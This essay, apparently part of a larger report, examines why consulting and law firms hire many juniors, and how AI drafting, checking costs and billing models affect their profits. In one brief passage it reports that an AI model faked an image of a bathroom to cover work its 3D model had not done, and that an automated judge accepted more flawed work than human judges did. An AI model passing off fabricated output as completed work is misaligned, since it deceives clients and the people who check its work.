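Maister gives the spare-hands view some support. He thinks brain surgery accounts for a very small percentage of the fees in any profession, and that clients are "buying less brain surgery and more aspirin", though he gives no figures. He also doubts that clients gain from having brain surgeons in training dispense the aspirin, since a focused pharmacy could hire people who cost less and wanted the job.

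On the US government's price lists, McKinsey's juniors cost about three times as much as IBM's. That gap is hard to explain if clients only want extra staff, because an agency that did would hire the cheaper ones. The extra money may buy a brighter junior, a better partner supervising her or a more impressive name, but the price lists don't show which.

Law firms' recent results are consistent with this. Zhang and colleagues report that revenue at the largest US firms grew 13 percent in 2025 while their billable hours barely rose, so clients paid far more for each hour. Demand grew faster at lower-priced firms, as one would expect if clients were sending them routine work and keeping the expensive firms for matters where judgement or reputation counts. Zhang and colleagues think much of that shift began before generative AI.

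Legitimacy is harder to test, because a director who wants cover for a decision has reason to describe it as a request for advice. Either way, he would hire a famous firm and want a senior partner to present the slides. Garicano and Hubbard's results make it unlikely that legitimacy explains most of what law firms sell, since a firm that sold only its name would have no reason to add associates as its lawyers specialised. But judges and opposing lawyers often scrutinise a law firm's work. Nobody is paid to attack the warehouse report, so legitimacy could well be a larger part of what consultancies sell.

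## Why do firms hire many more juniors than they promote?

Guru Associates, Maister's hypothetical consultancy, has five juniors and two managers for every senior (his word for a partner). It would have to grow impossibly fast to promote all its juniors. Even promoting fewer than half of them would require a lot of growth.

### Guru's promises

Maister assumes a junior at Guru works for four years and then has an 80 percent chance of becoming a manager. After four more years, a manager has a 50 percent chance of becoming a senior, because fewer people learn to handle clients. Anyone who misses a promotion leaves. So of every ten juniors Guru hires, four become seniors after eight years. Maister thinks a junior promotion rate below 80 percent would put off good recruits, and a higher one would leave no room for hiring mistakes.

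In the first year, two of Guru's eight managers reach the end of their four years. One becomes the firm's fifth senior and the other leaves. Guru's projects still need the same mix of people, so five seniors need ten managers, and only six remain. Guru promotes four of the five juniors whose time is up, and the fifth leaves. It now has fifteen juniors and needs twenty-five, so it hires ten.

| Year | Seniors | Managers | Juniors | Juniors hired that year | People who leave that year |
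|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 4 | 8 | 20 | | |
| 1 | 5 | 10 | 25 | 10 | 2 |
| 2 | 6 | 12 | 30 | 10 | 2 |
| 3 | 7 | 14 | 35 | 10 | 2 |
| 4 | 8 | 16 | 40 | 10 | 2 |
| 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 | 20 | 4 |
| 8 | 16 | 32 | 80 | 20 | 4 |

Hiring doubles in year five because the four people who became managers in year one now come up for promotion, and two of them become seniors. The firm doubles in size every four years, or about 19 percent growth a year. At that rate, its 32 professionals would become 32,768 in forty years, roughly as many people as BCG employs.

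The seniors don't earn more from this growth. By year five Guru's profit has risen from $1.68 million to $4.2 million, but ten seniors share it instead of four, so each still gets $420,000. Without the growth, promotions would reduce their income. If Guru promoted a manager to be its fifth senior in a year when it won no extra projects, overhead for one more professional would cut profit by $40,000, and each senior would get $328,000.

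Few firms can grow by 19 percent a year for long. To see how slower growth affects promotion, let *G* be Guru's size after four years divided by its size at the start. By then every manager has either become a senior or left. Guru has two managers per senior, so the share of managers it can promote is (*G* − 1) ÷ 2. All the new managers are former juniors, and the share of juniors it can promote is 2*G* ÷ 5.

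| Guru doubles in size every | Juniors who become managers | Managers who become seniors | Juniors who become seniors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 80% | 50% | 40% |
| 8 years | 57% | 21% | 12% |
| 16 years | 48% | 9% | 4.5% |
| Never | 40% | 0% | 0% |

The last row is zero because nobody retires in the example. If each senior served for twenty years, a Guru that had stopped growing would need one new senior every five years. In that time it would hire twenty-five juniors and promote one of them.

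This explains why there are few places at the top, but not why people who miss out must leave. Maister, like Swaine at Cravath, argues that a manager who stays blocks the juniors below. If the manager Guru passed over in year one had stayed, five juniors would have competed for three places instead of four, and their chances of promotion would have dropped from 80 to 60 percent. Still, a firm could be open about those odds and keep the experienced people it has trained. Economists have looked for stronger reasons to make them leave.

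### A contest for partnership

One theory treats promotion as a contest. In *Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts*, Lazear and Rosen (1981) compared paying workers for what they produce with paying them by their rank among colleagues. They showed that the two methods can give equally good incentives if workers don't mind risk. Paying by rank therefore suits an employer who can tell which of two people did better work but can't measure how much either produced.

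*Large Law Firm Misery* (Galanter and Palay, 1999) applies the idea to law firms. It starts with a lawyer who has more work from clients than she can do herself. David Dudley Field was in this position when, aged 56 and famous, he joined up with Thomas Shearman, a newly qualified 25-year-old with no clients. A partner who hires an associate risks him taking her clients, leaving before she has recovered the cost of training him, or slacking off. The associate also runs a risk, because if she promises to pay him for good work, she can save money by telling him that his work was poor, and he can't check.

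A tournament deals with both problems. The firm promises partnership to a fixed share of each entering class, say the best one in five. Partners must then promote the same number of associates however they rate each one, so they gain nothing by underrating anyone. Associates can check whether the firm kept its promise to earlier classes.

If firms worked this way, the share of each class that makes partner should be fairly steady. Kordana, in *Law Firms and Associate Careers*, looked at eighteen New York firms and found that it wasn't. At Milbank, 43 percent of the class that joined in 1982 became partners, but only 7 percent of the next year's class did. At Davis Polk, the share rose from 5 to 19 percent between the same two classes. Some of this is noise, because one or two people can change the percentage a lot in a small class. But a contest with an unpredictable number of promotions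 wouldn't reassure associates much, since partners could save money by promoting fewer of them.

Kordana also doubts that firms need a contest. Partners read and correct associates' drafts anyway, at the client's expense, and the firm records every hour. Many associates weren't competing for partnership in the first place. "Everyone knew very few people stayed for the long haul," said a former associate at Paul Weiss, another New York firm. Kordana, like Maister, thinks the kind of work determines how many associates a firm needs. Paul Weiss had 2.3 associates per partner in litigation, which involves reading huge numbers of documents, and 1.3 in tax.

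Galanter and Henderson (2008), in *The Elastic Tournament*, defend a looser version of the theory. Since 1978, the average number of partners at the 250 largest US firms had risen steadily, while the number of associates rose and fell with the economy. This pattern would fit firms that kept promoting people through bad years to protect their reputation with recruits. But firms also gain partners by hiring them from rivals and by merging, so the steady rise is only weak evidence that they kept their promises to promote.

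The hope of partnership surely makes many associates work harder, but it can't explain up-or-out by itself, because a contest for promotion doesn't require the losers to leave. Galanter and Palay's own rules allow a firm to keep them as employees.

### Finding people whom clients trust

A firm may also hire extra juniors because it can't tell in advance which of them will be able to win clients. An interview can show that a 22-year-old is good with numbers, but not whether a finance director will hire her for a project in fifteen years. Tarki and Raczynski (2026), in *AI Is Upending How Consulting Firms Hire Talent*, write that professional firms traditionally did little early screening for leadership. They hired large groups for routine work and expected most to leave.

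On this view, the junior years are a long and fairly profitable test. Firms should therefore be most selective at the step where client skills start to matter. Guru is, though Maister made up its percentages to fit his experience. Firms should also hire fewer people if they find a better test.

Kaniel and Orlov (2020), in *Intermediated Asymmetric Information, Compensation, and Career Prospects*, model how a firm can profit from dismissing people who have performed well so far. At first only the firm knows how able its people are, so it can pay the best of them less than they are worth. As they build a public record of successes, clients learn how good they are and the firm loses this advantage. It then starts to dismiss people whose records look good but whom it knows to be slightly weaker. Staying becomes a mark of quality, so those who stay accept less than they could earn elsewhere. According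 to Kaniel in the University of Rochester's *Why top firms paradoxically fire good workers* (2025), the firm's threat is that if it lets someone go, everybody will think she was the worst of the group.

The model fits promotion patterns at prestigious law firms. Above the Law's *Which Biglaw Firms Promote The Most (And Least) To Partnership?* (2015) found that more prestigious firms generally promoted a smaller share of their lawyers, and that some firms' promotion rates were at least ten times those of others. Recruits may accept the lower odds because partners at prestigious firms earn more. As Galanter and Henderson point out, a 10 percent chance of $2 million a year is worth the same on average as a 40 percent chance of $500,000.

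But the pattern might come from arithmetic, because a slow-growing firm with many associates can't promote a large share of them, whatever its partners know about their ability. In Galanter and Henderson's data, the ten firms whose partnerships had grown most slowly had 2.59 associates per partner, against 1.39 at the others, and much higher profits. Wachtell is as prestigious as any firm in New York but has few associates per partner today. In Kordana's figures, it promoted at least half the associates in four of its six entering classes in the 1980s to partner. That suggests growth and leverage matter more than prestige.

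### Keeping the partners honest

*Two-sided Uncertainty and "Up-or-Out" Contracts* (Kahn and Huberman, 1988) gives a better reason for the "out". Suppose a lawyer costs her firm $300,000 a year, and the partners promise her $400,000 if she becomes worth $500,000 to them. She spends years learning their methods and their clients' habits, which would be little use to her elsewhere. Once she is worth $500,000, the partners can tell her that she isn't good enough, keep her on at $300,000, and make $200,000 a year from her instead of $100,000. If she expects this, she won't spend those years learning.

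Under an up-or-out rule, partners can't deny a good junior promotion and keep profiting from her work. If they say she isn't good enough, they have to let her go, so they do better by promoting her. Firms sometimes lose useful people this way, but juniors wouldn't believe the promise of promotion if firms could keep those they passed over.

The theory fits best where skills are useful at only one firm, but much of what a junior lawyer or consultant learns is useful at other firms too. *Standard Promotion Practices Versus Up-or-Out Contracts* uses a different model and reaches nearly the opposite conclusion, that firms use up-or-out when firm-specific skills matter little and ordinary promotion when they matter a lot. This seems to fit law and consulting better.

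Recent history also fits poorly with Kahn and Huberman's explanation. Many law firms now keep lawyers on as non-equity partners or permanent associates, which up-or-out was meant to rule out. According to Maister, the big accounting firms have also moved away from the rule as they realised how much of their work is pharmacy. If juniors had trusted partners only because of the rule, these firms should have had trouble recruiting, yet Simpson Thacher prospered after adding its non-equity tier. Perhaps competition now has the same effect as the rule, because partners who undervalue a good associate will probably lose her if rivals are bidding for her.

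### Who pays for the training?

Juniors who leave take their training with them. The economist Gary Becker saw that this should discourage firms from teaching skills that other firms can use. A rival could let another firm train a lawyer, then hire her by offering higher pay with the money it saved on training.

Garicano explains in Silicon Continent's *The AI Becker problem* that juniors at professional firms learn by doing routine work that clients pay for, so the firms recover much of the training cost as they go. A law firm, for example, can bill clients $400 to $600 an hour for a first-year associate to review contracts.

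A hypothetical junior costs her firm $200,000 a year in pay and overhead. In her first year she bills $250,000, but her seniors spend $100,000 worth of time teaching her and correcting her work, so the firm loses $50,000. In her second year she bills $350,000 and needs half as much help, so the firm makes $100,000, which covers the first-year loss by the middle of the year. If a rival hires her in year three, the firm loses the future profits from her work but has already recovered its investment. Had she spent the first year in a classroom and billed nothing, the firm would have lost $300,000 and needed three more years of $100,000 profits to recover it.

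A junior covers the cost of her training by earning the firm more than it pays her, but she could not necessarily earn more elsewhere. In the mid-1990s, according to Kordana, most large Chicago law firms paid new lawyers $70,000, while a big bank's legal department paid $60,000 and the city government paid $34,428. Large firms could offer both the training and the best salary because clients paid a markup on routine work. Garicano worries that AI will do that work instead of juniors.

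### The value of leaving

Most juniors leave long before the firm decides whether to make them partners. Guru needs only about 4 percent of its juniors and managers to leave each year to keep its pyramid in balance. Maister writes that many consultancies usually lose 20 to 25 percent a year, and sometimes 30. If 25 percent left every year, only a tenth of an entering class would remain after eight years.

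Many juniors who leave had always planned to. Maister calls a few years at a famous firm a "post-post-graduate" degree, and people who have one often get jobs they couldn't otherwise have reached as quickly. Prestigious firms help them find those jobs. This makes it easier to recruit the next class, because a firm that promotes only a minority of its juniors would struggle to attract good people if it couldn't place the rest well.

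Law firms provide some evidence for this. *Advantages of Losing Employees to the Competition*, from the McDonough School of Business, describes a study of Am Law 200 firms over nine years, which found that a firm can become more attractive to recruits when its people leave for higher-status employers. This doesn't show that a firm gains when people leave for other employers.

Former juniors also become clients. The supermarket's finance director may once have been an analyst at the consultancy he now hires, so he knows how it works and whom to call. At McKinsey's government rates, one project like his brings in more than an analyst bills in a year and a half, so a firm has good reason to part on friendly terms with the juniors it doesn't promote.

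### Long hours and learners

Juniors are the first to suffer from the contest for promotion. In 1933, the legal scholar Karl Llewellyn wrote that a young man in a big law firm "sweats twelve hours a day" in the hope of a partnership. Galanter and Palay blame the contest more than lawyers' greed. If every associate bills 200 extra hours to get ahead of the others, nobody's rank changes, but at KM/JD Consulting's model firm those hours are worth $150,000 a year to each partner.

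The evidence is mixed on whether this makes lawyers miserable. Galanter and Palay cite a survey of University of Michigan law graduates five years out, in which those at big firms were less satisfied with everything except their pay than those in government, companies or legal aid. Other surveys found no significant link between satisfaction and firm size.

High turnover also means that many of the people on a project are new. If a quarter of a firm's juniors leave and are replaced each year, a quarter of its juniors are beginners even when the firm isn't growing. At Guru, which is also growing, ten of the twenty-five juniors are new in year one. A client who hires three juniors from a firm with 25 percent turnover has a better than even chance that at least one of them is in their first year.

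Galanter and Henderson report that by 2007 the dean of Stanford Law School counted clients' resistance to paying for associates' training among the main changes in large-firm practice. If a client refuses to pay for a first-year associate, the firm must cover the cost of that year itself and again faces Becker's problem.

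## How much junior work can AI do, and at what checking cost?

AI can now draft much of what juniors draft, and experts often rate its work as highly as a professional's. It is less reliable at completing long pieces of work without errors or important omissions. A firm's savings therefore depend heavily on who checks the work and how long that takes.

### Experiments with consultants, lawyers and accountants

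In the best-known experiment, run at BCG in 2023, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*) randomly assigned 758 consultants to work without AI, with GPT-4 (then OpenAI's best model), or with GPT-4 and a short training in its use. Some of the consultants had to invent a new shoe and plan its launch, which suited the model well. On these tasks, those with AI completed 12 percent more of the work, were 25 percent faster, and produced answers that graders rated about 40 percent better.

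The other consultants had to tell a company which of its brands to invest in. The researchers designed this case so that the spreadsheet looked complete but the interview notes changed the answer. About 84 percent of consultants without AI got it right. Those with AI were 19 percentage points less likely to, and they finished sooner. They may have trusted the model too much. Lijo (2026) points out in *Counting the Bandages* that they may also have had little reason to check carefully in an experiment, and the published data can't separate the two explanations.

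*AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz et al., 2025) reports a similar trial in which senior law students did six tasks typical of a junior lawyer's work. On tasks with a clear gain, productivity rose by 34 to 140 percent with o1-preview, a general OpenAI model, and by 38 to 115 percent with Vincent AI, a legal tool that looks up real documents before it answers. Students who used o1-preview wrote deeper analysis but handed in more hallucinations (facts or sources the model had made up). Students who used Vincent AI handed in about as many hallucinations as those who worked without AI.

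The evidence on accountants is weaker. *Human + AI in Accounting* (Choi and Xie, 2025) surveyed 277 accountants and studied the records of 79 small and mid-sized firms. Accountants who used AI supported 55 percent more clients a week, and firms that used it closed their monthly books 7.5 days sooner. But the tools were not assigned at random, so some users may have been more efficient to begin with.

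Average gains can also hide losses on individual tasks. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) compares the time experts take with AI and alone, including setup, waiting and corrections. The experts using AI took longer on some tasks. Different experts worked with and without AI, so differences between them may explain part of the gap.

### Scores on professional work in late 2026

Experiments on people take a long time, and most of these used models that are now far behind the best. Benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a common marking scheme, are more up to date.

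For OpenAI's *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) recruited professionals from 44 occupations, with an average of 14 years' experience, and had them turn their own work into tasks. A typical task takes an expert seven hours. Other experts compared a model's work with a human's without knowing which was which. The most common reason models lost was that they had not followed all the instructions.

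Mercor, a company that recruits professionals to write training data and tests for AI, runs the APEX benchmarks. The original APEX consists of written questions in banking, consulting, law and medicine, and GPT-5 led it with 64.2 percent at launch, according to Sacra. *APEX-Agents* (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, 2026) is closer to a junior's actual work. Teams of former bankers, consultants and lawyers acted out whole projects for five to ten days, with one member playing the client. An agent gets the resulting emails, spreadsheets and slides, along with a request that would take an experienced professional an hour or two. To pass, it must meet every criterion on the marker's list.

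Mercor has since made the tasks clearer, which raised scores. It also stopped rewarding models for giving several answers in the hope that one was right. *Introducing APEX-Agents 1.1* (Bennett, Vidgen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best model passed about two thirds of the tasks in this revised version.

Harvey, a company that sells AI to law firms, has the strictest test for legal work. Its Legal Agent Benchmark covers 24 practice areas, and a model must meet every criterion to pass. The highest pass rate rose from about 7 percent in May 2026 to 25 percent in October, according to Zhang and colleagues, and Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1* reports 27.1 percent in November.

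The Remote Labor Index uses real freelance projects with a median length of about 11.5 hours, according to Scale, which helped create it. Much of the work is design, architecture and video, so this index is the least relevant to consultancies and law firms. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives the index's latest scores, and Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* gives the latest for APEX and GDPval.

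| Test | What counts as success | Earlier best score | Latest best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| APEX | Meeting experts' criteria on a written question | 64.2% (GPT-5, 2025) | 81.1% (Gemini 4 Argon) |
| APEX-Agents | Meeting every criterion, using project files | 24.0% (Gemini 3 Flash, January 2026) | 68.6% (Claude Fable 5.1, September 2026) |
| GDPval | Matching or beating an expert's work | 47.6% (Claude Opus 4.1, 2025) | 88.3% (Claude Opus 5.5) |
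| Remote Labor Index | Matching or beating a paid freelancer's work | 2.5% (2025) | 15.8% (Claude Fable 5, July 2026) |
| Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark | Meeting every criterion | About 7% (May 2026) | 27.1% (Gemini 4 Argon, November 2026) |

The table shows the direction of the gains more reliably than their exact size, because some tasks and marking methods changed between the two dates. Mercor doesn't explain how it marked GDPval, so its score may not be comparable with one given by human experts. Artificial Analysis, which runs its own tests of models, got a top full-pass score of only 59.1 percent on APEX-Agents, from Alibaba's Qwen4 Max.

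AI models score higher in consulting than in any other pyramid profession. Claude Opus 5.5 fully passed 80 percent of the consulting tasks in APEX-Agents in September, according to Mercor's *Best AI models for management consulting agents*. Gemini 4 Argon has the best score on Mercor's accounting test, at 71.5 percent.

Models are also inconsistent. GPT-6 Astra, the most consistent of the top models on the revised APEX-Agents, passed all four attempts on only 56.3 percent of tasks. In some cases, a model found the instruction it needed in the project's emails on one attempt but didn't look for it on the next.

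These tests cover only part of a professional's job. GDPval leaves out work that depends on tacit knowledge or on talking to other people. Vidgen and colleagues surveyed 227 experienced analysts, consultants and lawyers and found that they spent 47 percent of their time on core work. The rest was unproductive or went on meetings, messages, administration and learning.

### How a good draft fails the whole job

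On Harvey's benchmark, Gemini 4 Argon met 96.3 percent of the criteria but fully passed only 27.1 percent of the tasks. Most of this gap comes from multiplication. The benchmark launched with 75,000 criteria for over 1,200 tasks, according to Baruo (2026), in *Harvey Unveils Initial Results of Legal AI Benchmark LAB*, which is about 60 per task. If a model has a 96.3 percent chance of meeting each criterion, and its misses are unrelated, its chance of meeting all 60 is

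0.963⁶⁰ ≈ 10 percent

The real figure is higher, presumably because the model makes several mistakes on some tasks and none on others. Tasks in Mercor's *APEX-Agents 1.1* average about four criteria, and the same model would pass all four 86 percent of the time. So the low scores on Harvey's test may be due more to its longer list of criteria than to law being harder than consulting.

One missed risk could change the price of an acquisition. In one of Harvey's tasks, one company is buying another, and the model must find every contract the sale would affect, such as one that a supplier can cancel if the owner changes. The task has 57 criteria, covering nine legal issues hidden in the documents. Clawdbytes (2026) quotes Harvey's view that a report with eight of ten risks "is not 80% useful; it is materially incomplete".

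Still, all-or-nothing marking is harsh, and the AI models that do the marking make mistakes. The marker that Vidgen and colleagues used wrongly failed 1.9 percent of the criteria that an answer had met. If Harvey's markers did the same, and their mistakes were unrelated, even a perfect answer to a task with 60 criteria would pass less than a third of the time. The Vals AI leaderboard also doesn't include human associates, many of whom would surely fail with a first draft; the manager on the warehouse project sends most drafts back.

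Averages also hide weaknesses in single skills. *Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026) uses a theoretical model in which output is assumed to depend heavily on a worker's weakest skill. A worker who scores nine at one necessary skill and one at another has an overall competence of 1.8, well below the average of five. That assumption seems reasonable for the warehouse report, since excellent slides are little use if the rent figure is wrong.

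A model that meets more of a task's criteria may also make more things up. In Artificial Analysis' *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark*, any hallucination that would mislead the reader on a substantive point reduces the score for that task to zero. OpenAI's Astra for Law 6.2 leads with 20.8 percent and made about three such errors per hundred tasks. Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 met slightly more of the criteria but made 168 errors per hundred tasks and scored 8.9 percent. A law firm that chose between the two only by criteria met would pick the one that needs far more checking.

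### The cost of checking a memo

Suppose a memo takes an associate ten hours, and she costs the firm $150 an hour. An AI draft takes two hours to check, and one draft in four is so poor that she must write the memo from scratch. The cost of running the model is small enough to ignore, because even Astra for Law costs only about $7 per task on Harvey's benchmark.

| Who writes and who checks | Checking | Rewriting, on average | Total |
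|---|---|---|---|
| Associate writes | | | $1,500 |
| AI writes, associate checks | 2 × $150 = $300 | ¼ × $1,500 = $375 | $675 |
| AI writes, partner checks | 2 × $600 = $1,200 | ¼ × $1,500 = $375 | $1,575 |

The firm saves $825 per memo if an associate can check the draft, but loses $75 if it needs a partner's judgement. The calculation values the associate's time at cost and the partner's at the billing rate, on the assumption that the partner could have sold those two hours to another client.

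The checker's seniority matters more here than the model's failure rate. AI would save money if an associate checked the drafts and fewer than four in five needed rewriting, but it would save only $300 with a partner checking, even if none needed rewriting. Partners would have reviewed the associate's memo anyway, so the only partner time to count is the extra time they spend because an AI wrote the draft. If the associate checks it first, about 80 extra minutes of a partner's time would cancel the saving.

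Two hours is a realistic guess for reviewing an AI draft of a seven-hour task. Lijo calculates from GDPval's figures that review time alone would limit GPT-5 to making experts 3.6 times faster, which implies nearly two hours of review for a task of that length. Once experts also redid the failures, GPT-5 made them only 1.12 to 1.39 times faster. OpenAI's announcement left out review time when it described the models as roughly a hundred times faster than experts.

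Drafts from better models need fewer rewrites. If only one memo in twenty needed rewriting, the associate's route would cost $375, but $300 of that would be checking, so the firm would have to check less to save much more.

How much checking is worthwhile depends on how much harm a missed error does. Lijo gives an example in which an error takes five minutes to find on average and ten minutes to fix, but loses the firm ten hours if it gets out. Checking is then worthwhile as long as more than about 0.85 percent of drafts contain an error. Above that level, a better model saves time but leaves the same share of errors in the finished work, because a sensible checker looks less hard. Cutting the error rate from 10 percent to 1 percent saves about 12 minutes of checking per draft. To be 95 percent confident that a model was good enough to leave unchecked, the firm would have to check 352 drafts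 and find no errors. These results depend on Lijo's assumptions about how quickly people find errors, which he didn't test on people.

Checkers who trust a model too much look more productive than they are. In the same example, someone who thinks the model is ten times more reliable than it is can save 12 minutes per draft, but the extra errors leave the firm 33.5 minutes worse off overall. Lijo tested this on an AI reviewer checking short financial briefs. When told that the drafts had a tenth of their true error rate, the reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief. It let a wrong figure through in 22.5 percent of briefs, compared with none when given the true rate.

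The firm can also calculate how much an error would have to cost to cancel its savings. Suppose AI saves $825 per memo but lets through three extra serious errors per hundred memos. The firm gains only if such an error costs less than $825 ÷ 0.03 = $27,500. A wrong date in a research note will probably cost much less than that, but a missed pension liability in a takeover could cost many times more.

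A second AI can help with the checking, but it can't yet replace a person on difficult work. On the Center for AI Safety's Remote Labor Index, human judges accepted 6.3 percent of GPT-5.5's projects, while an automated judge accepted 17.9 percent. In one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake a picture of a bathroom that its own 3D model didn't show. A checker would have had to open the 3D file to notice. But results did improve when a second AI criticised the work before submission and the first one revised it.

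### Deloitte's report to the Australian government

In 2025, Australia's employment department published a Deloitte report on the computer system that penalises jobseekers who miss their obligations. The department had agreed to pay about A$440,000 for the report. Chris Rudge, a researcher at the University of Sydney, noticed that some of the academic works it cited did not exist. The report also contained a made-up quotation from a court judgment.

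Deloitte issued a corrected version in October, which disclosed that it had used OpenAI's GPT-4o for part of the work. The firm agreed to repay the final instalment of its fee. It did not attribute the errors to the model, though invented references were a common failing of models from that period. The department said that the report's recommendations still stood, so the advice may have been sound even though the footnotes were unreliable.

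A junior who wrote that section by hand would probably have avoided these errors without special effort. She would have had to find and open a judgment to quote it. Juniors also notice that one file gives costs in thousands and another in millions, that a lease has a page missing, or that last year's total doesn't match this year's opening figure. Firms seldom budgeted for this kind of checking because juniors did it as they drafted. When an AI writes the draft, somebody has to do the checking as a separate job.

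The low hallucination rate of Astra for Law suggests that invented sources are becoming less of a problem, at least with the best models. Omissions are harder to catch. A checker can confirm a citation in a minute, but to find out whether a report has left out a contract, she may have to read all the contracts. That is close to the job the associate did before, so checking time could fall more slowly than the number of errors.

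### When clients say no

Some clients don't allow AI on their work at all. Zhang and colleagues note that some companies restrict AI through outside-counsel guidelines, which are the rules they set for their law firms, or through instructions on a particular matter. A law firm may also need the client's consent before it puts confidential documents into an AI tool.

Zhang and colleagues model a client's decision to allow AI as a trade-off between a fixed benefit and a risk that grows with the amount at stake. Suppose a client expects AI to be worth $20,000 on each matter, but fears that mistakes or leaks will cost 0.1 percent of the matter's value. The client will then allow AI on matters worth up to $20 million and forbid it on larger ones. If clients do reason this way, they will ban AI mainly on the big matters that bring in the highest fees. Zhang and colleagues assume this reasoning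 and don't measure how common such bans are.

If the firm that saves $825 on each AI-drafted memo were barred from using AI on two memos in five, its average saving would fall to $495 per memo. It would also have to keep enough associates to write those two by hand.

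## What does cheaper drafting do to a firm's profits?

Cheaper drafting lowers a firm's costs, but it can lower its fees by more. One way to compare the two effects is with KM/JD Consulting's model law firm, which has 100 partners, who each make $960,000 a year, and 250 associates, who bill $300 an hour and cost the firm $150 an hour. If AI cuts the associates' hours by 40 percent, after counting the time they spend checking its drafts, 150 associates can do the work of 250.

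At an assumed $150 an hour, associates cost the firm 31 percent of its fees. That assumption is probably not far off, since the average US law firm spends 32 percent of its revenue on fee-earning staff, according to Thomson Reuters' *2026 Report on the State of the US Legal Market* (2026).

### Billing by the hour

The associates used to bill 500,000 hours a year and now bill 300,000, so the firm loses $60 million in fees. The firm saves $30 million by employing 100 fewer associates. Profit falls from $96 million to $66 million, and each partner makes $660,000, which is 31 percent less than before.

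Dawson (2026), in *AI Efficiency vs. the Billable Hour*, explains that the American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 bars lawyers from billing for hours that AI saved them. This affects most legal work, because clients still pay 90 percent of their legal fees at standard hourly rates, according to Thomson Reuters' data.

The firm's average rate rises from $369 to $400 an hour because the partners' more expensive hours now make up a larger share of the total, but its profits fall. A partner who looked only at the average rate would think the firm was doing well. Edge International's *Will AI change Maister’s four profit levers?* predicts that rate-based measures will become less meaningful as firms earn more of their revenue from sources other than billed time.

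Brown, MacEwen and Stanton (2024), in *Exploring the Impact of AI on the Economics of BigLaw*, cite a milder calculation by the Legal Value Network, an industry group. If partners' hours fall by 5 percent and everyone else's by 20 percent, revenue falls by 13 percent and profit margins by 7 percent. The results are nearly the same for KM/JD's firm. Its revenue falls by 14 percent, and its margin drops from 40 to 37 percent, a 7 percent fall. Each partner's income, however, would drop by a fifth.

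The loss would be smaller at a firm that already fails to collect for much of its associates' time. Thomson Reuters reports that firms collect for 85.6 percent of that time on average, and suggests that AI can remove hours clients weren't paying for anyway. At that rate, the model firm's associates would work 584,000 hours to get paid for 500,000. If AI cut those 584,000 hours by 40 percent and clients paid for all the rest, each partner would make about $811,000. This is the best case, because part of the uncollected 14.4 percent is discounts that clients will still want.

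### Fixed fees and the break-even share

If the firm charged fixed fees and clients kept paying them in full, fees would stay at $240 million while costs fell to $114 million. Each partner would make $1.26 million.

Somewhere between $660,000 and $1.26 million, the partners are no better or worse off than before. For each hour that AI replaces, the firm gives up $300 in fees and saves $150 in costs, so it breaks even if it can still charge $150 for the work:

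break-even share of fees = 1 − (cost per hour ÷ billing rate) = 1 − (150 ÷ 300) = 50 percent

The firm must therefore keep $30 million of the $60 million. It could cut clients' total bills by 12.5 percent without reducing the partners' profits. A firm with a markup multiple of 3 would have to keep about 67 percent (1 − ⅓) of the fees for the replaced work.

The share of old fees that the firm must keep rises if partners have to check AI drafts more closely than they checked associates' work. Suppose each partner spends another 150 unbillable hours a year on checking, which is only four and a half minutes for each associate hour that AI replaced. If partners could otherwise have sold those hours at $600 each, the firm loses $9 million and must keep 65 percent of its old fees. Dawson cites a survey by Foxit, a document-software company, in which checking wiped out most or all of the time that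 AI saved. If that happened at the model firm, AI wouldn't free 100 associates.

### Raising rates

A firm that bills by the hour can try to raise its rates instead. The model firm's partners bill a total of 150,000 hours a year, so raising their rate from $600 to $800 an hour would bring in $30 million and restore income per partner to $960,000. Raising the associates' rate from $300 to $400 would do the same, and so would a 17 percent increase for everyone. Clients would still pay 12.5 percent less in total than before AI.

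Thomson Reuters doubts that clients would accept a bill of $2,000 an hour for an associate, even if she did what used to be ten hours' work in that time. But partners can restore their profit with a smaller increase than they would need to restore their revenue. If a ten-hour job now takes an associate two hours, she must bill $1,500 an hour to bring in the old $3,000. At $900 an hour, she would bring in $1,800, and because the job now costs the firm only $300, the profit would be $1,500, the same as before. That rate is still triple her old one, which would be hard to explain to a client.

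Zhang and colleagues show why a prestigious firm might be able to raise its rates even as it loses work. In their model, the firm charges one price for two kinds of matter. Suppose the best price would be $200 above cost for matters that clients could easily take to a cheaper firm, and $400 above for the rest. If half the firm's work is of each kind, its best single price is about $267 above cost. If AI then helps cheaper rivals win so much of the easily moved work that it makes up only a quarter of the firm's remaining matters, the best single price rises to $320 above cost. The firm makes more on each remaining matter but has fewer of them, so higher rates don't necessarily restore its profits.

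### More matters, and the partners' time

Firms can also use the saved hours on other work, and Harris reports in *From 40 Hours To 4* that some already do. But each new matter needs a partner as well as associates, and the model firm's partners already bill 1,500 hours a year. To keep all 250 associates busy, the firm would need two thirds more matters, and therefore 67 more partners. If its fixed costs grew in proportion, each partner would still make $660,000. Even if everyone fit into the same offices at no extra cost, each partner would make only $936,000.

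The firm can raise profit per partner by taking on more work only if AI saves partners' time too. If AI cut the partner hours on each matter by a quarter, a partner could handle a third more matters a year. The firm would then need 200 associates, and each partner would make $810,000. If partner hours fell by 40 percent, the same as associate hours, each partner would again make $960,000.

| Case | Fees | Costs | Profit per partner |
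|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | $240m | $144m | $960,000 |
| Hourly billing, same rates | $180m | $114m | $660,000 |
| Fixed fees, paid in full | $240m | $114m | $1,260,000 |
| Firm keeps half the fees for the replaced work | $210m | $114m | $960,000 |
| Firm keeps 65 percent; each partner spends 150 unbilled hours checking | $210m | $114m | $960,000 |
| Hourly billing, partners' rate raised to $800 | $210m | $114m | $960,000 |
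| Hourly billing, two thirds more matters, 67 more partners | $300m | $190m | $660,000 |
| Hourly billing, a quarter less partner time per matter, a third more matters | $210m | $129m | $810,000 |

The last case depends on the firm finding enough clients. Frisby warns in *Inverting the Pyramid* that a firm may suffer if AI frees capacity and no new demand fills it. If the model firm's partners needed a quarter less time for each matter but won no extra work, they would make only $435,000 each.

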